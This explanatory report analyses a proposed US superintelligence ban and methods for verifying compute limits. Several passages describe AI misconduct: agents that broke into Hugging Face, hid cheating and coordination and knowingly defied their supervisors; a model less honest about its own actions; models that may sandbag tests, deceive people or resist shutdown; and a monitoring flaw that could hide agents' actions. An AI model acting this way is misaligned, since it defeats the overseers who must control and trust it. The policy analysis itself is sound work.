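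More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates and political figures from the left and the right, had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The total has since passed 134,000. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* says AI tools could still help people flourish and solve pressing problems, and the signatories were not asking for an end to AI in general.

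The statement does not specify who would decide whether the conditions hold. If 80% of AI researchers thought superintelligence could be safe but most specialists in AI safety disagreed, each group could claim to represent scientific opinion. Public buy-in could mean a poll, a vote in Congress or a referendum, in one country or in all of them. Scientists would also have to agree that superintelligence will be safe before anyone has built it, based on theory and experiments with weaker systems.

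Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, turned the idea into a bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. They announced it on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September. The ban is permanent, so nobody would have to judge whether scientists agree. Even if they did agree, Congress would have to pass a new law before anyone could develop superintelligence.

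*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) also describes a pause on other advanced AI, followed by a system of federal charters. *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (Tom's Guide, 2026) adds that the ban would cover acquiring and distributing superintelligence, so an American company could not buy it from a foreign developer.

| Part of the bill | What it would restrict | When |
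|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | Developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing it | Permanently |
| Precursor rules | Systems with certain dangerous abilities | Immediately |
| Pause | Work on systems that took 10^25 or more operations to train | Until a new department is fully staffed and has set clear rules |
| Charters and approvals | Building, selling and releasing those advanced systems | After the pause |

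### "Match or exceed" and "exceeds"

The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, have described the banned systems in two ways. Their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system with abilities that "match or exceed" those of humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks", as well as any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level. Their 23 September press release, which appears in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers instead to AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". Stan's account of the bill's text agrees with the later description.

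The first wording would ban more than superintelligence as most people use the term. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) distinguishes superintelligence, which would surpass human reasoning, from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would equal it. A ban on systems that "match" people would cover AGI too. On the day the sponsors announced their bill, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra with the slogan "Welcome to the AGI era". If that was literally true, the first wording would have made Astra illegal from the start. But the slogan doesn't establish that Astra matches people, and the internal data from OpenAI and Google that Naam cites suggest that AI still handles much shorter tasks in real work than in benchmarks.

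Neither summary specifies which humans to compare a system with, and this may matter more than the verb. Suppose officials test a model in 20 fields. It beats the average adult in 15, ties in three and loses in two. Against the best specialist in each field, it wins in four, ties in three and loses in 13. Both wordings ban the model if the standard is the average adult. If the standard is the specialist, the later wording allows it, because the model wins in only four fields. The early wording might still ban it, depending on whether a court considers the seven fields where it wins or ties a "broad range".

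The result also depends on how officials divide human ability into fields. If they count programming as one field, a model that programs brilliantly is ahead of humans in one more field, but if they split it into web design, databases, chip software and so on, the same model could be ahead in most fields.

| System and comparison | "Match or exceed", broad range | "Exceeds", most domains |
|---|---|---|
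| AlphaFold | Allows it, since it works in one field | Allows it |
| GPT-6 Astra and an average adult | Probably bans it | Possibly bans it |
| GPT-6 Astra and the best specialists | Could go either way | Probably allows it |

The *Statement on Superintelligence* uses a stricter definition in its accompanying text, describing AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". A law with this definition would almost certainly allow Astra. It would interfere less with existing products, but it would also let developers get much closer to the danger before the ban applied.

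The second half of the bill's definition covers AI that could destroy or disempower humanity, whether or not it is good at most things. The early summary included systems capable of "overthrowing or undermining" the US government, but the press release includes only overthrowing it. The change matters for 2026 systems because a model that could hack federal agencies or run a large disinformation campaign might undermine a government without coming close to overthrowing it.

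The press release also leaves out the phrase about easy modification. Without such a clause, a developer could stop just short of the limit and let its customers push the model past it with better software tools or a little more reinforcement learning. Officials enforcing the clause would have to test both the model and what others could turn it into.

### A test before the capability exists

The main problem with banning a capability is that nobody can test a model before it exists, and better wording would not solve this. Under the Sanders-Casar ban, a developer starting a training run would not know for certain whether the resulting model would be legal, and by the time it found out, it might already have committed the crime of developing superintelligence. MIRI's draft treaty avoids this problem by limiting compute instead.

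Developers could forecast a model's score and leave a safety margin. If the forecast errors follow a bell curve, the highest score to aim for is

target = legal limit − z × σ,

where σ is the typical size of the error and z depends on how small a chance of crossing the limit the law accepts. For a 1% chance, z is about 2.33. With a limit of 200 points on some test and a typical error of 5 points, the developer would have to aim for 188. If models improve by 15 points a year, this margin is worth about nine months of progress. If the typical error is 10 points, the target falls to 177 and the margin grows to about a year and a half.

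This method works best for gradual improvements that resemble earlier ones. A new training technique could produce a jump outside the usual range of errors, and the law would matter most in that case.

Officials cannot directly test whether a system could disempower humanity, and no score can settle the question. They would have to test separate abilities, such as hacking, persuasion, copying itself and long-term planning, and then argue about whether these together would be enough. A system might also hide what it can do. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to conceal their cheating and coordination, and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions.

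Enforcement has a similar timing problem. According to Tom's Guide, the new department could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled, and would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. These powers would be useful against a moderately dangerous system, but one that could overthrow a government might also be able to resist disconnection or copy itself elsewhere first, so the ban has to prevent the most dangerous systems from being built.

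### Precursor characteristics

The bill tries to identify the kind of AI it would prohibit with a list of "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's examples are a system's capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify its own functions. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office also mentions systems that can subvert commands to shut down (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*).

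These abilities can appear long before a system outperforms humans in most fields, and officials can test for most of them. To measure uplift, researchers could give two groups the same harmless laboratory task, similar to a step in making a weapon, and let one group use the model and the other only a search engine. If 12 of 100 people succeed with the model and four of 100 without it, the model has tripled the success rate. To test whether a system resists shutdown, engineers could order it to stop partway through each of thousands of tasks and count how often it interferes.

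Such tests still leave some uncertainty. If a system shuts down in all of 1,000 trials, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 0.3%. A system that handled a million tasks a day could still fail to stop up to 3,000 times a day if someone tried to interrupt every task. Congress or the department would also have to decide how much uplift is too much, because any model that explains chemistry well provides some.

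The exact wording on deception affects which models the bill would ban. Roll Call refers to a *capacity* to deceive humans, which almost any chatbot has, since it can write a false sentence when a user asks it to play a liar. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) refers to models that *try* to deceive people or escape human oversight. This is narrower and closer to the danger, but it could still cover the agents in the Hugging Face attack and GPT-6.1 Astra, which was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done.

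Accounts of the bill differ on what would happen to such a system. Casar described a ban on systems that display the characteristics. Stan reports that the bill's summary lists a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign. According to the sponsors' press release, the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. These accounts could describe steps in one process, in which a developer must first try to remove the ability and may not keep the system if that fails. If the ban applied as soon as a test found a precursor, developers would have a strong reason not to test for one.

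### AI that builds AI

Casar told reporters that the bill also bans "AI building AI". According to Common Dreams, this ban targets recursive self-improvement without human input, which Amodei also opposes.

If the ban covers only research done without any human input, it would have little effect today. Claude writes most of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, but people still choose the projects and approve the results. A company could also keep a process legal by having one engineer click "approve" on work that nobody has time to understand.

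A ban on all use of AI in AI research would be much easier to check and would slow the leading companies immediately. It would also end practices that Amodei considers unremarkable, such as using AI to filter data. An intermediate rule could require a person to choose each experiment and explain the result to an auditor. It would be harder to enforce than either extreme, but it would address the worry that researchers will lose track of how their own systems improve.

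### The pause on advanced AI

The temporary pause has the clearest limit in the bill. It would start immediately and cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. Developers can calculate a model's total in advance, so officials could stop a planned model on that basis alone, without having to know whether it might be superintelligent.

The compute threshold is a tenth of the one in the three main licensing bills. GPT-4 exceeded it in 2023, and a training run at the threshold costs about $10 million to $21 million at 2024 rental prices. DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120B took less compute, so developers could keep training models like those.

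At the speed Meta's engineers measured, 100,000 H100s running for five months would perform about 5 × 10^26 operations, or 50 times the threshold of 10^25. This is a rough minimum for Astra's training. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a run just below the threshold could match Astra after about three and a half years. The pause therefore leaves a wide margin at first, but it would have to end or tighten before efficiency gains eliminated that margin.

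How long it would last is hard to predict. It would end when the new department is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Federal agencies often take a year or more to write a major rule because they must publish a draft and consider comments. The Department of Homeland Security opened about three months after Congress created it in November 2002, but it took over existing agencies and their employees. An AI department would have to recruit many of its experts from the companies it regulates. "Fully staffed" is also a strange test, since large agencies nearly always have vacancies.

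The president would have a lot of influence over when the pause ended. A president who opposed it could fill the department quickly and approve weak rules, while a supporter could take years to finish hiring. A deadline for the rules that only Congress could extend would reduce this discretion.

Existing products would probably stay available. "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT," Casar said. But OpenAI keeps training the models behind ChatGPT after release, and a strict pause on developing advanced systems might stop that work, including training to fix a safety fault. Congress could avoid this by exempting repairs, but companies would then have a reason to label other improvements as repairs.

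### Charters, approvals and prison terms

After the pause, the Act would regulate advanced AI more strictly than any of the main licensing bills would. Any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the Department of Artificial Intelligence. It would have to file a plan before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. Regulators, advised by a board of scientific and technical experts, would have full access to the company's systems, staff and facilities.

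The charter would give officials some control over internal use, which approval before release does not cover. If a company ran a dangerous model on its own network, the department could revoke its charter even if no customer had used the model. The plan filed before development would also help with the timing problem, because officials could compare the planned compute and methods with earlier runs, demand a larger safety margin, or require tests partway through training.

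Tom's Guide reports that certain company decision-makers, and people outside companies, could face up to 20 years in prison for recklessly violating the law. Companies could lose their charters and have to surrender their technology to the government for destruction. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) explains that the harshest sanction, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", would force a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. A laboratory that expected superintelligence to earn trillions might accept even a very large fine, so prison and dissolution are probably better deterrents.

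The criminal penalties also make the bill's vague definition a bigger problem. American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it lets officials enforce it arbitrarily. The sponsors compare their penalties with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, but experts can agree on whether a device is a nuclear weapon much more easily than on whether a model exceeds humans in most domains.

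The recklessness requirement gives engineers some protection, because recklessness in American criminal law usually means knowing of a serious risk and ignoring it. An engineer whose model turned out unexpectedly capable should therefore be safe. But an engineer can hardly know the risk of crossing a threshold that nobody has defined. Prosecutors would have a much stronger case against someone who started a run of 10^26 operations during the pause or released a model without approval. The department could make the permanent ban clearer by publishing a list of tests and passing scores, though developers might then design models to stay just under each score.

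### Benefits, China and the sponsors' replies

President Trump told the United Nations in September that he would not "stifle growth" of a technology he expects to be bigger than the industrial revolution. Casar replies that the bill would not pause all AI, and he has expressed excitement about possible medical breakthroughs. Specialised systems like AlphaFold could continue if they stayed below 10^25 operations. But scientists also use large general-purpose models, and during the pause they could use only existing ones. The permanent ban would also rule out any medical benefits of a safe superintelligence. The *Statement on Superintelligence* would let people reconsider giving those up.

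The sponsors think the danger outweighs this. Sanders told reporters that if AI executives admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them build even more advanced products. Some employees of the leading companies agree. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and that nobody should gamble on it. Swante Scholz, who works at Google DeepMind but was speaking for himself, expects the current course to end in catastrophe.

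A harder objection is that Chinese companies might keep training AI models during an American pause. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement. He replied that no other industry runs on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument for binding rules, and Sanders's office supports it by listing earlier promises from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop if their models became too dangerous. But in that reply Casar did not say what the United States should do if Chinese companies keep training.

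Sanders comes closer to answering this when he points to Ronald Reagan, who negotiated the 1987 nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. The bill would require the new department and the State Department to seek agreements banning superintelligence everywhere, and would make it American policy to use export controls for the same purpose. But the treaty had both sides destroy missiles and inspect each other's sites, whereas the bill would have the United States stop first and negotiate afterwards. Setting up a cabinet department could easily take longer than the six months to a year in which MIRI and the AI Futures Project think China would catch up.

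Stopping first might still make the American offer more credible, because Chinese leaders could see that the United States was serious. To limit the harm from failed talks, Congress could let some training resume if China refused to join by a certain date. Lifland favours something similar, but the sponsors' summaries contain no such clause. Such a clause would weaken the pause and give American companies that want to resume a reason to hope the talks fail.

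Even some groups worried about superintelligence have not endorsed the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking the subject seriously but said "a more measured approach" was necessary. He has called for an enforceable and verifiable deal between the United States and China.

### After the November elections

The bill was still in committee in the autumn, according to Tom's Guide, and like the licensing bills it will lapse in January unless it passes. Its sponsors had said it should be a top priority if Democrats won both chambers. Democrats did win both, but the bill faces the same obstacles in the Senate and the White House as the licensing bills. Trump told the United Nations that "we will only encourage superintelligence".

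## Detecting violations: what the limits depend on

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would have the United States seek a worldwide ban, but a government is unlikely to keep to a ban for long if it cannot check that its rivals are complying. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues that an agreement's political feasibility can depend on how well each state can tell whether the others are complying. Companies under a domestic rule have a similar worry, since a company that obeys loses ground to competitors that secretly break the rule.

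How hard it is to catch a violator depends on what an inspector has to see.

| What the inspector must see | Limits that depend on it | Main methods |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings and chips | Construction moratorium; production stop; hardwired pause | Satellite images, power records, chip registers, factory inspections |
| What the chips are doing | Ceilings on training runs; caps on R&D compute; reserved shares for customers | Logs, cloud reporting, power measurements, repeating a sample of the work |
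| What researchers are doing | Research bans; waiting periods before a new model may help with research | Resident auditors, code reviews, interviews, whistleblowers |
| What a model can do | Ban on superintelligence; other capability limits | Tests of the model |

Violations generally get harder to detect from the top of the table to the bottom. A large data centre stays where it is, and an inspector can count the chips inside. But those chips can run a model for customers one hour and train a new one the next, so a limit on training requires continuous monitoring. A limit on research is hard to check because researchers can work out a new method on a handful of chips and leave few traces. Inspectors can check a capability limit only after someone has built the model, and they have to interpret tests that the model may deliberately fail.

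MIRI's researchers rank these methods in a different order in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. They rate the technology for outside tests of models as highly ready, and location tracking built into chips as not ready. But their grades measure whether a lack of technology prevents a method from being used, and a government could start testing models immediately without being able to trust the results.

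### Finding hidden chips

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcing a compute limit into three jobs: making sure new chips go to monitored sites, finding undeclared existing chips, and stopping monitored sites from breaking the rules. The eight proposals they reviewed focus most on the third job. Seven of the eight include on-site inspectors, but the plans by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Aguirre list no way to find hidden sites.

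This is a serious omission, because Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as the compute needed for a violation shrinks. Inspectors can still follow new chips from the few factories that make them and, as a last resort, cut the power to a monitored site, but a small undeclared site looks like any other building.

Analysts searching satellite images look mainly for cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual on a building of its size. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore put the lower limit for detection by satellite at roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents.

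To see what this means for a limit on training, suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about what Meta's engineers measured. A site with 10,000 chips then performs 10^25 operations in

10^25 ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days.

| Chips at the site (H100-equivalents) | Can satellite images reveal it? | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP | Time for 10^27 FLOP |
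|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Yes, unless someone hides it well | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 10,000 | Mostly, if nobody hides it | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 1,000 | Seldom | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years | 79 years |
| 100 | No | 9.5 months | 8 years | 79 years | About 800 years |

Satellite images are therefore a reasonable way to enforce the ceiling of 10^27 FLOP in *A Narrow Path*, because a site small enough to escape notice would need more than eight years to reach it. They are of little use for MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, which the same site could reach in about three days. MIRI's draft treaty depends much more on knowing where each chip went.

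The figure of 10,000 rests on a single test. A program that Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centres found every site above 10 megawatts in his sample. It missed all the smaller ones, but the sample included only four. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the figure assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten think even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents might escape detection.

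Electricity records can help if utilities cooperate. A data centre draws a steady load day and night, but so do smelters, cryptocurrency mines and cold stores. A site that generates its own power would not appear in a utility's records. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to visit them all. The estimate rises to between 10,000 and 30,000 for data centres above 0.1 megawatts.

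### Registers and cloud reporting

A chip register avoids much of this searching by recording each chip when it leaves the factory and each time it changes hands. Inspectors then have to confirm that the chips are still where the register lists them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests video inspections of data centres and random return requests, which require an owner to send back chosen chips at short notice. Chips could also report their location by exchanging signals with several servers, since the delay in each exchange limits how far the chip can be from that server. But according to MIRI, current chips are not secure enough to stop a well-resourced attacker from faking a chip's reply.

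These methods detect violations but do not stop them. If an owner cannot return a chip, someone still has to investigate, and the chip may already be in another country.

Many developers rent their chips, so a register of owners would not reveal who was using them. Cloud companies could report their large customers and how much compute each one used. Five of the eight proposals require some reporting of compute use, but only two require cloud companies to verify who their customers are. Because five companies own 71% of the world's AI compute, a rule for a few firms would cover most of it. But each cloud company sees only its own part of a customer's work, so a regulator would have to combine the companies' reports. Even then, the reports would show how much compute a customer used more clearly than what it was for.

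### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors can check what a customer or developer is using the chips for by requiring the operator to keep logs, then rerunning a sample of the work on hardware the inspectors trust. They can also measure power use or network traffic from outside, which reveals less about the company's models and data.

A recent experiment with power measurements is encouraging. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) attached a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current for more than 23 hours. He fitted a statistical model to the patterns of permitted work, so that any other pattern would trigger an alarm. The system caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. Some earlier systems, which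 were built from examples of training, did much worse when the training was disguised in a way those examples didn't include. In one study, detection fell to 43%.

Kimpson tested a single chip running a small model. False alarms could become a problem at a larger site, since 100,000 chips with the same rate per chip would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. A large training run occupies many chips, so inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and look for thousands at the same moment, but his experiment did not test this.

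The system also depends on an honest recording of permitted work. If the recording is corrupt, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign of a fault, so inspectors would have to supervise the recording closely. They could also run training themselves to check whether the monitor reacts, though Kimpson found that this exposes only some of the failures.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes to record all data entering and leaving a cluster, without needing a processor that both sides trust. This would give inspectors raw evidence, but they would still have to determine whether the operator had described the work correctly and whether the rules allowed it.

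Limits on how people use AI are harder to check than limits on training. *The Closing Window* notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, too few for satellite images to reveal.

### What researchers are doing

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that could help enforce a research ban, from code reviews to sting operations. Scher cites an estimate that developing about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100s. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so researchers who wanted to advance the frontier would eventually need more chips, which would make them easier to notice.

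People are often a better source of evidence than chips. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. If a company violated S. 2938 for a year and was fined $1 million a day, the same percentages would give an informant about $37 million to $110 million. A secret government project would pay no fine to share with informants, so Scher suggests offering them and their families asylum. Whistleblowers can reveal projects that inspectors would miss, but they may not come forward.

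Scher also wants inspectors to be able to search a suspected site at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members the right to demand such inspections, but none has ever used it. The right may deter some violators even if nobody uses it, but governments may also hesitate to accuse a powerful country without strong evidence.

AI could make research both easier and harder to monitor. Inspectors could use AI systems to read a company's code and messages, and the AI Futures Project points out that the inspectors could wipe a system's memory afterwards to protect the company's secrets. But if AI systems do the forbidden research, tracking the thousands or tens of thousands of people capable of doing it no longer helps much.

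### Whole-Lab Inspection

Choussat and Khoja (2026) argue in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that the United States and China could verify a slowdown without any new technology. Under their proposal, Whole-Lab Inspection, each country would station inspectors inside the other's frontier companies. The inspectors could enter offices and data centres, question employees, and read internal messages, code, work logs and records of compute use, but they could not change anything.

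The method could help enforce limits that are hard to check from outside. Inspectors could look at the largest jobs on the company's chips and ask whether they were capabilities research. They could also limit how long AI agents work without supervision, or allow post-training for safety while forbidding it for programming. As a precedent, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants since 1978.

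Many people expect governments to reject inspections that reveal trade secrets. Choussat and Khoja reply that these secrets already leak through staff who change jobs, published research and espionage. That is partly true, but inspectors with access to everything would learn much more, much sooner. If the agreement then collapsed, the country that had been behind would be closer to the frontier than before. This drawback would be smaller under Plan A, because companies would have to publish their research anyway.

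Choussat and Khoja also point to the American and Russian inspectors who counted nuclear warheads at each other's bases. Counting warheads, which are physical objects, is more like counting chips than reading a company's code. The precedent shows that rivals can accept foreign inspectors at very sensitive sites, but it is weaker evidence that they would let those inspectors read everything inside.

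The inspectors would also depend partly on the company's own monitoring. METR and Redwood Research, for example, found a flaw in OpenAI's monitoring that could have hidden agents' actions from inspectors too. The AI Futures Project thinks resident auditors should be enough for domestic rules but wants stronger hardware checks for an international deal, because a government has more means of tampering with data centres than a company does.

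Whole-Lab Inspection covers only known companies. To find hidden projects, Choussat and Khoja would compare chipmakers' production and sales records with the compute that companies declare, then check satellite images and electricity use. Their plan could begin quickly at the leading companies, but finding a secret project would still depend on the same registers and searches that every other plan relies on.

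### Models that nobody can take back

To enforce a capability limit, inspectors must first confirm that they are testing the right model. A company could submit a weaker version, so MIRI suggests secure hardware that would prove the tested model is the one the company uses. Testing the right model may still not be enough, because MIRI thinks AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to measure them.

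If a test shows that a model is too capable, deleting it may not solve the problem. *The Closing Window* explains that developers store many copies during training, and the weights of the leading open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A developer could delete every copy and still be unable to prove it to another government. *The Closing Window* therefore favors preventing dangerous models from being trained.

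### Four ways that limits leak

A developer might divide a training run among many small sites. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes from simulations that such runs could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold, though at a higher cost than in a single data centre. His estimates for the largest runs are uncertain, because the biggest published example used only about a hundredth as much compute. MIRI's rule that networked chips count as one cluster makes such a run illegal but does not help inspectors find it. Rahman expects little from monitoring internet traffic. He recommends chip registers, whistleblower programmes, and a registration rule based on a cluster's memory as well as its speed. A good chip register should work well against divided runs, because they are inefficient and so need more chips.

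Better algorithms reduce the number of chips a violator needs. If the compute needed for a model falls threefold a year, a project that takes 100,000 chips today will take 10,000 in just over two years. A site with 10,000 chips is about the smallest that satellite images can reliably reveal. *The Closing Window* cites estimates of progress as high as 60-fold a year, and at that rate the same drop would take less than seven months. A research ban would slow this progress but is hard to enforce, so governments would do better to register chips early, while a violation still takes a large site.

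Unregistered chips may be a bigger problem than supporters of a hardwired pause assume. Krueger's team thinks governments could locate and govern more than 99.9% of existing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that researchers can trace much of the rest, but that would still leave on the order of a million chips, or about 5%, unaccounted for.

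This greatly affects how long a secret project would take. A training run ten times the size of GPT-6 Astra's would take almost 21 years on 20,000 hidden chips but could take five months on a million. The comparison exaggerates the danger, since these chips probably have many owners, and governments can demand sales records that Epoch AI cannot see. Still, nobody has demonstrated anything close to 99.9%. *The Closing Window* adds that governments might stockpile chips before an agreement takes effect, or refuse to let inspectors into military data centres.

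Work can also continue in countries the rule doesn't cover. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because China would then have nothing new to copy.

These two estimates imply that China on its own would advance at between a third and two-thirds of the current American pace. The United States might then be able to slow to about half speed for several years and keep most of its lead. But if American companies kept releasing models, Chinese companies could keep copying them and would advance faster. The MIRI draft treaty puts the time to catch up at only about six months. With that figure, China's pace would be between two-thirds and four-thirds of the current American pace, which leaves little room for the United States to slow down alone.

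An agreement between the United States and China would close the largest gap, but not all of them. Most AI chips are in American data centres, but *The Closing Window* reports that the number in smaller countries is growing quickly. Researchers could also move to a country that refuses inspections. The United States and China could press their allies to join, though this would get harder as more countries became capable of frontier work.

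### Breakout time

Inspectors may need months to find a violation, and governments may need longer to respond. In nuclear arms control, breakout time is how long a country would need to build a bomb if it stopped obeying the rules. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep that time at a year or more.

In September 2026, an advocate of a pause applied this idea to AI. The advocate argued that governments should not permit models just short of dangerous capabilities, because a violator could then reach those capabilities before anyone reacted. More capable models also speed up AI research, so the last stage of progress would be the fastest. The proposal would set the limit low enough that a skilled, well-funded team would need two to three years to get from there to dangerous capabilities. If that estimate proved too optimistic, governments might still have a year to respond.

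To test the argument, suppose that danger begins at 100 points on a capability scale. The table compares a violator that gains 20 points every 12 months with one that speeds up, taking 24 months to get from 40 to 60, 12 months from 60 to 80, and six months from 80 to 100.

| Highest permitted capability | Breakout time at a constant pace | Breakout time at an accelerating pace |
|---|---|---|
| 40 points | 36 months | 42 months |
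| 60 points | 24 months | 18 months |
| 80 points | 12 months | 6 months |

A higher permitted level leaves less time in both columns because the violator has less distance to cover. The central claim therefore does not depend on recursive self-improvement. Acceleration matters most near the limit. If governments need nine months to detect and stop a violation, a limit of 80 points is safe at a constant pace but not at an accelerating one.

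The limits also depend on how many chips a violator has. A secret project with 10,000 chips would probably advance much more slowly than a leading company with more than a million, so governments could permit more capable models if they controlled chips more tightly, as the proposal recognises. If a country openly left the agreement, others would know immediately, but it could use all its chips at once.

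The proposal would be hard to put into practice because nobody can measure how close AI is to becoming dangerous. Inspectors in Iran could weigh uranium and count centrifuges, and physicists knew how much uranium a bomb required. By contrast, even within the AI Futures Project, median forecasts of when AI will fully automate coding range from 2027 to 2030. That three-year range is as long as the breakout time the proposal is meant to guarantee.

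The proposal may also come too late for some models. Its author thinks that at the current pace, AI could improve itself without human help within one to two years, which is shorter than the breakout time the proposal aims for. The author would therefore destroy the weights of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1 models. But other governments could not verify that every copy was gone, so a cheater might keep one while honest companies gave theirs up. Destroying weights would also set companies back only as far as the best open-weight models, which the author puts six to eight months behind the leaders.

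A limit low enough to guarantee two or three years of breakout time would also keep researchers out of felipecalerof's critical window, where he thinks preparation does the most good. How low to set the limit depends partly on how quickly inspectors can find a violation. If they could find one within weeks, governments could let researchers work with more capable models and still have time to respond, but they would need a much lower limit if a hidden project could go unnoticed for a year.
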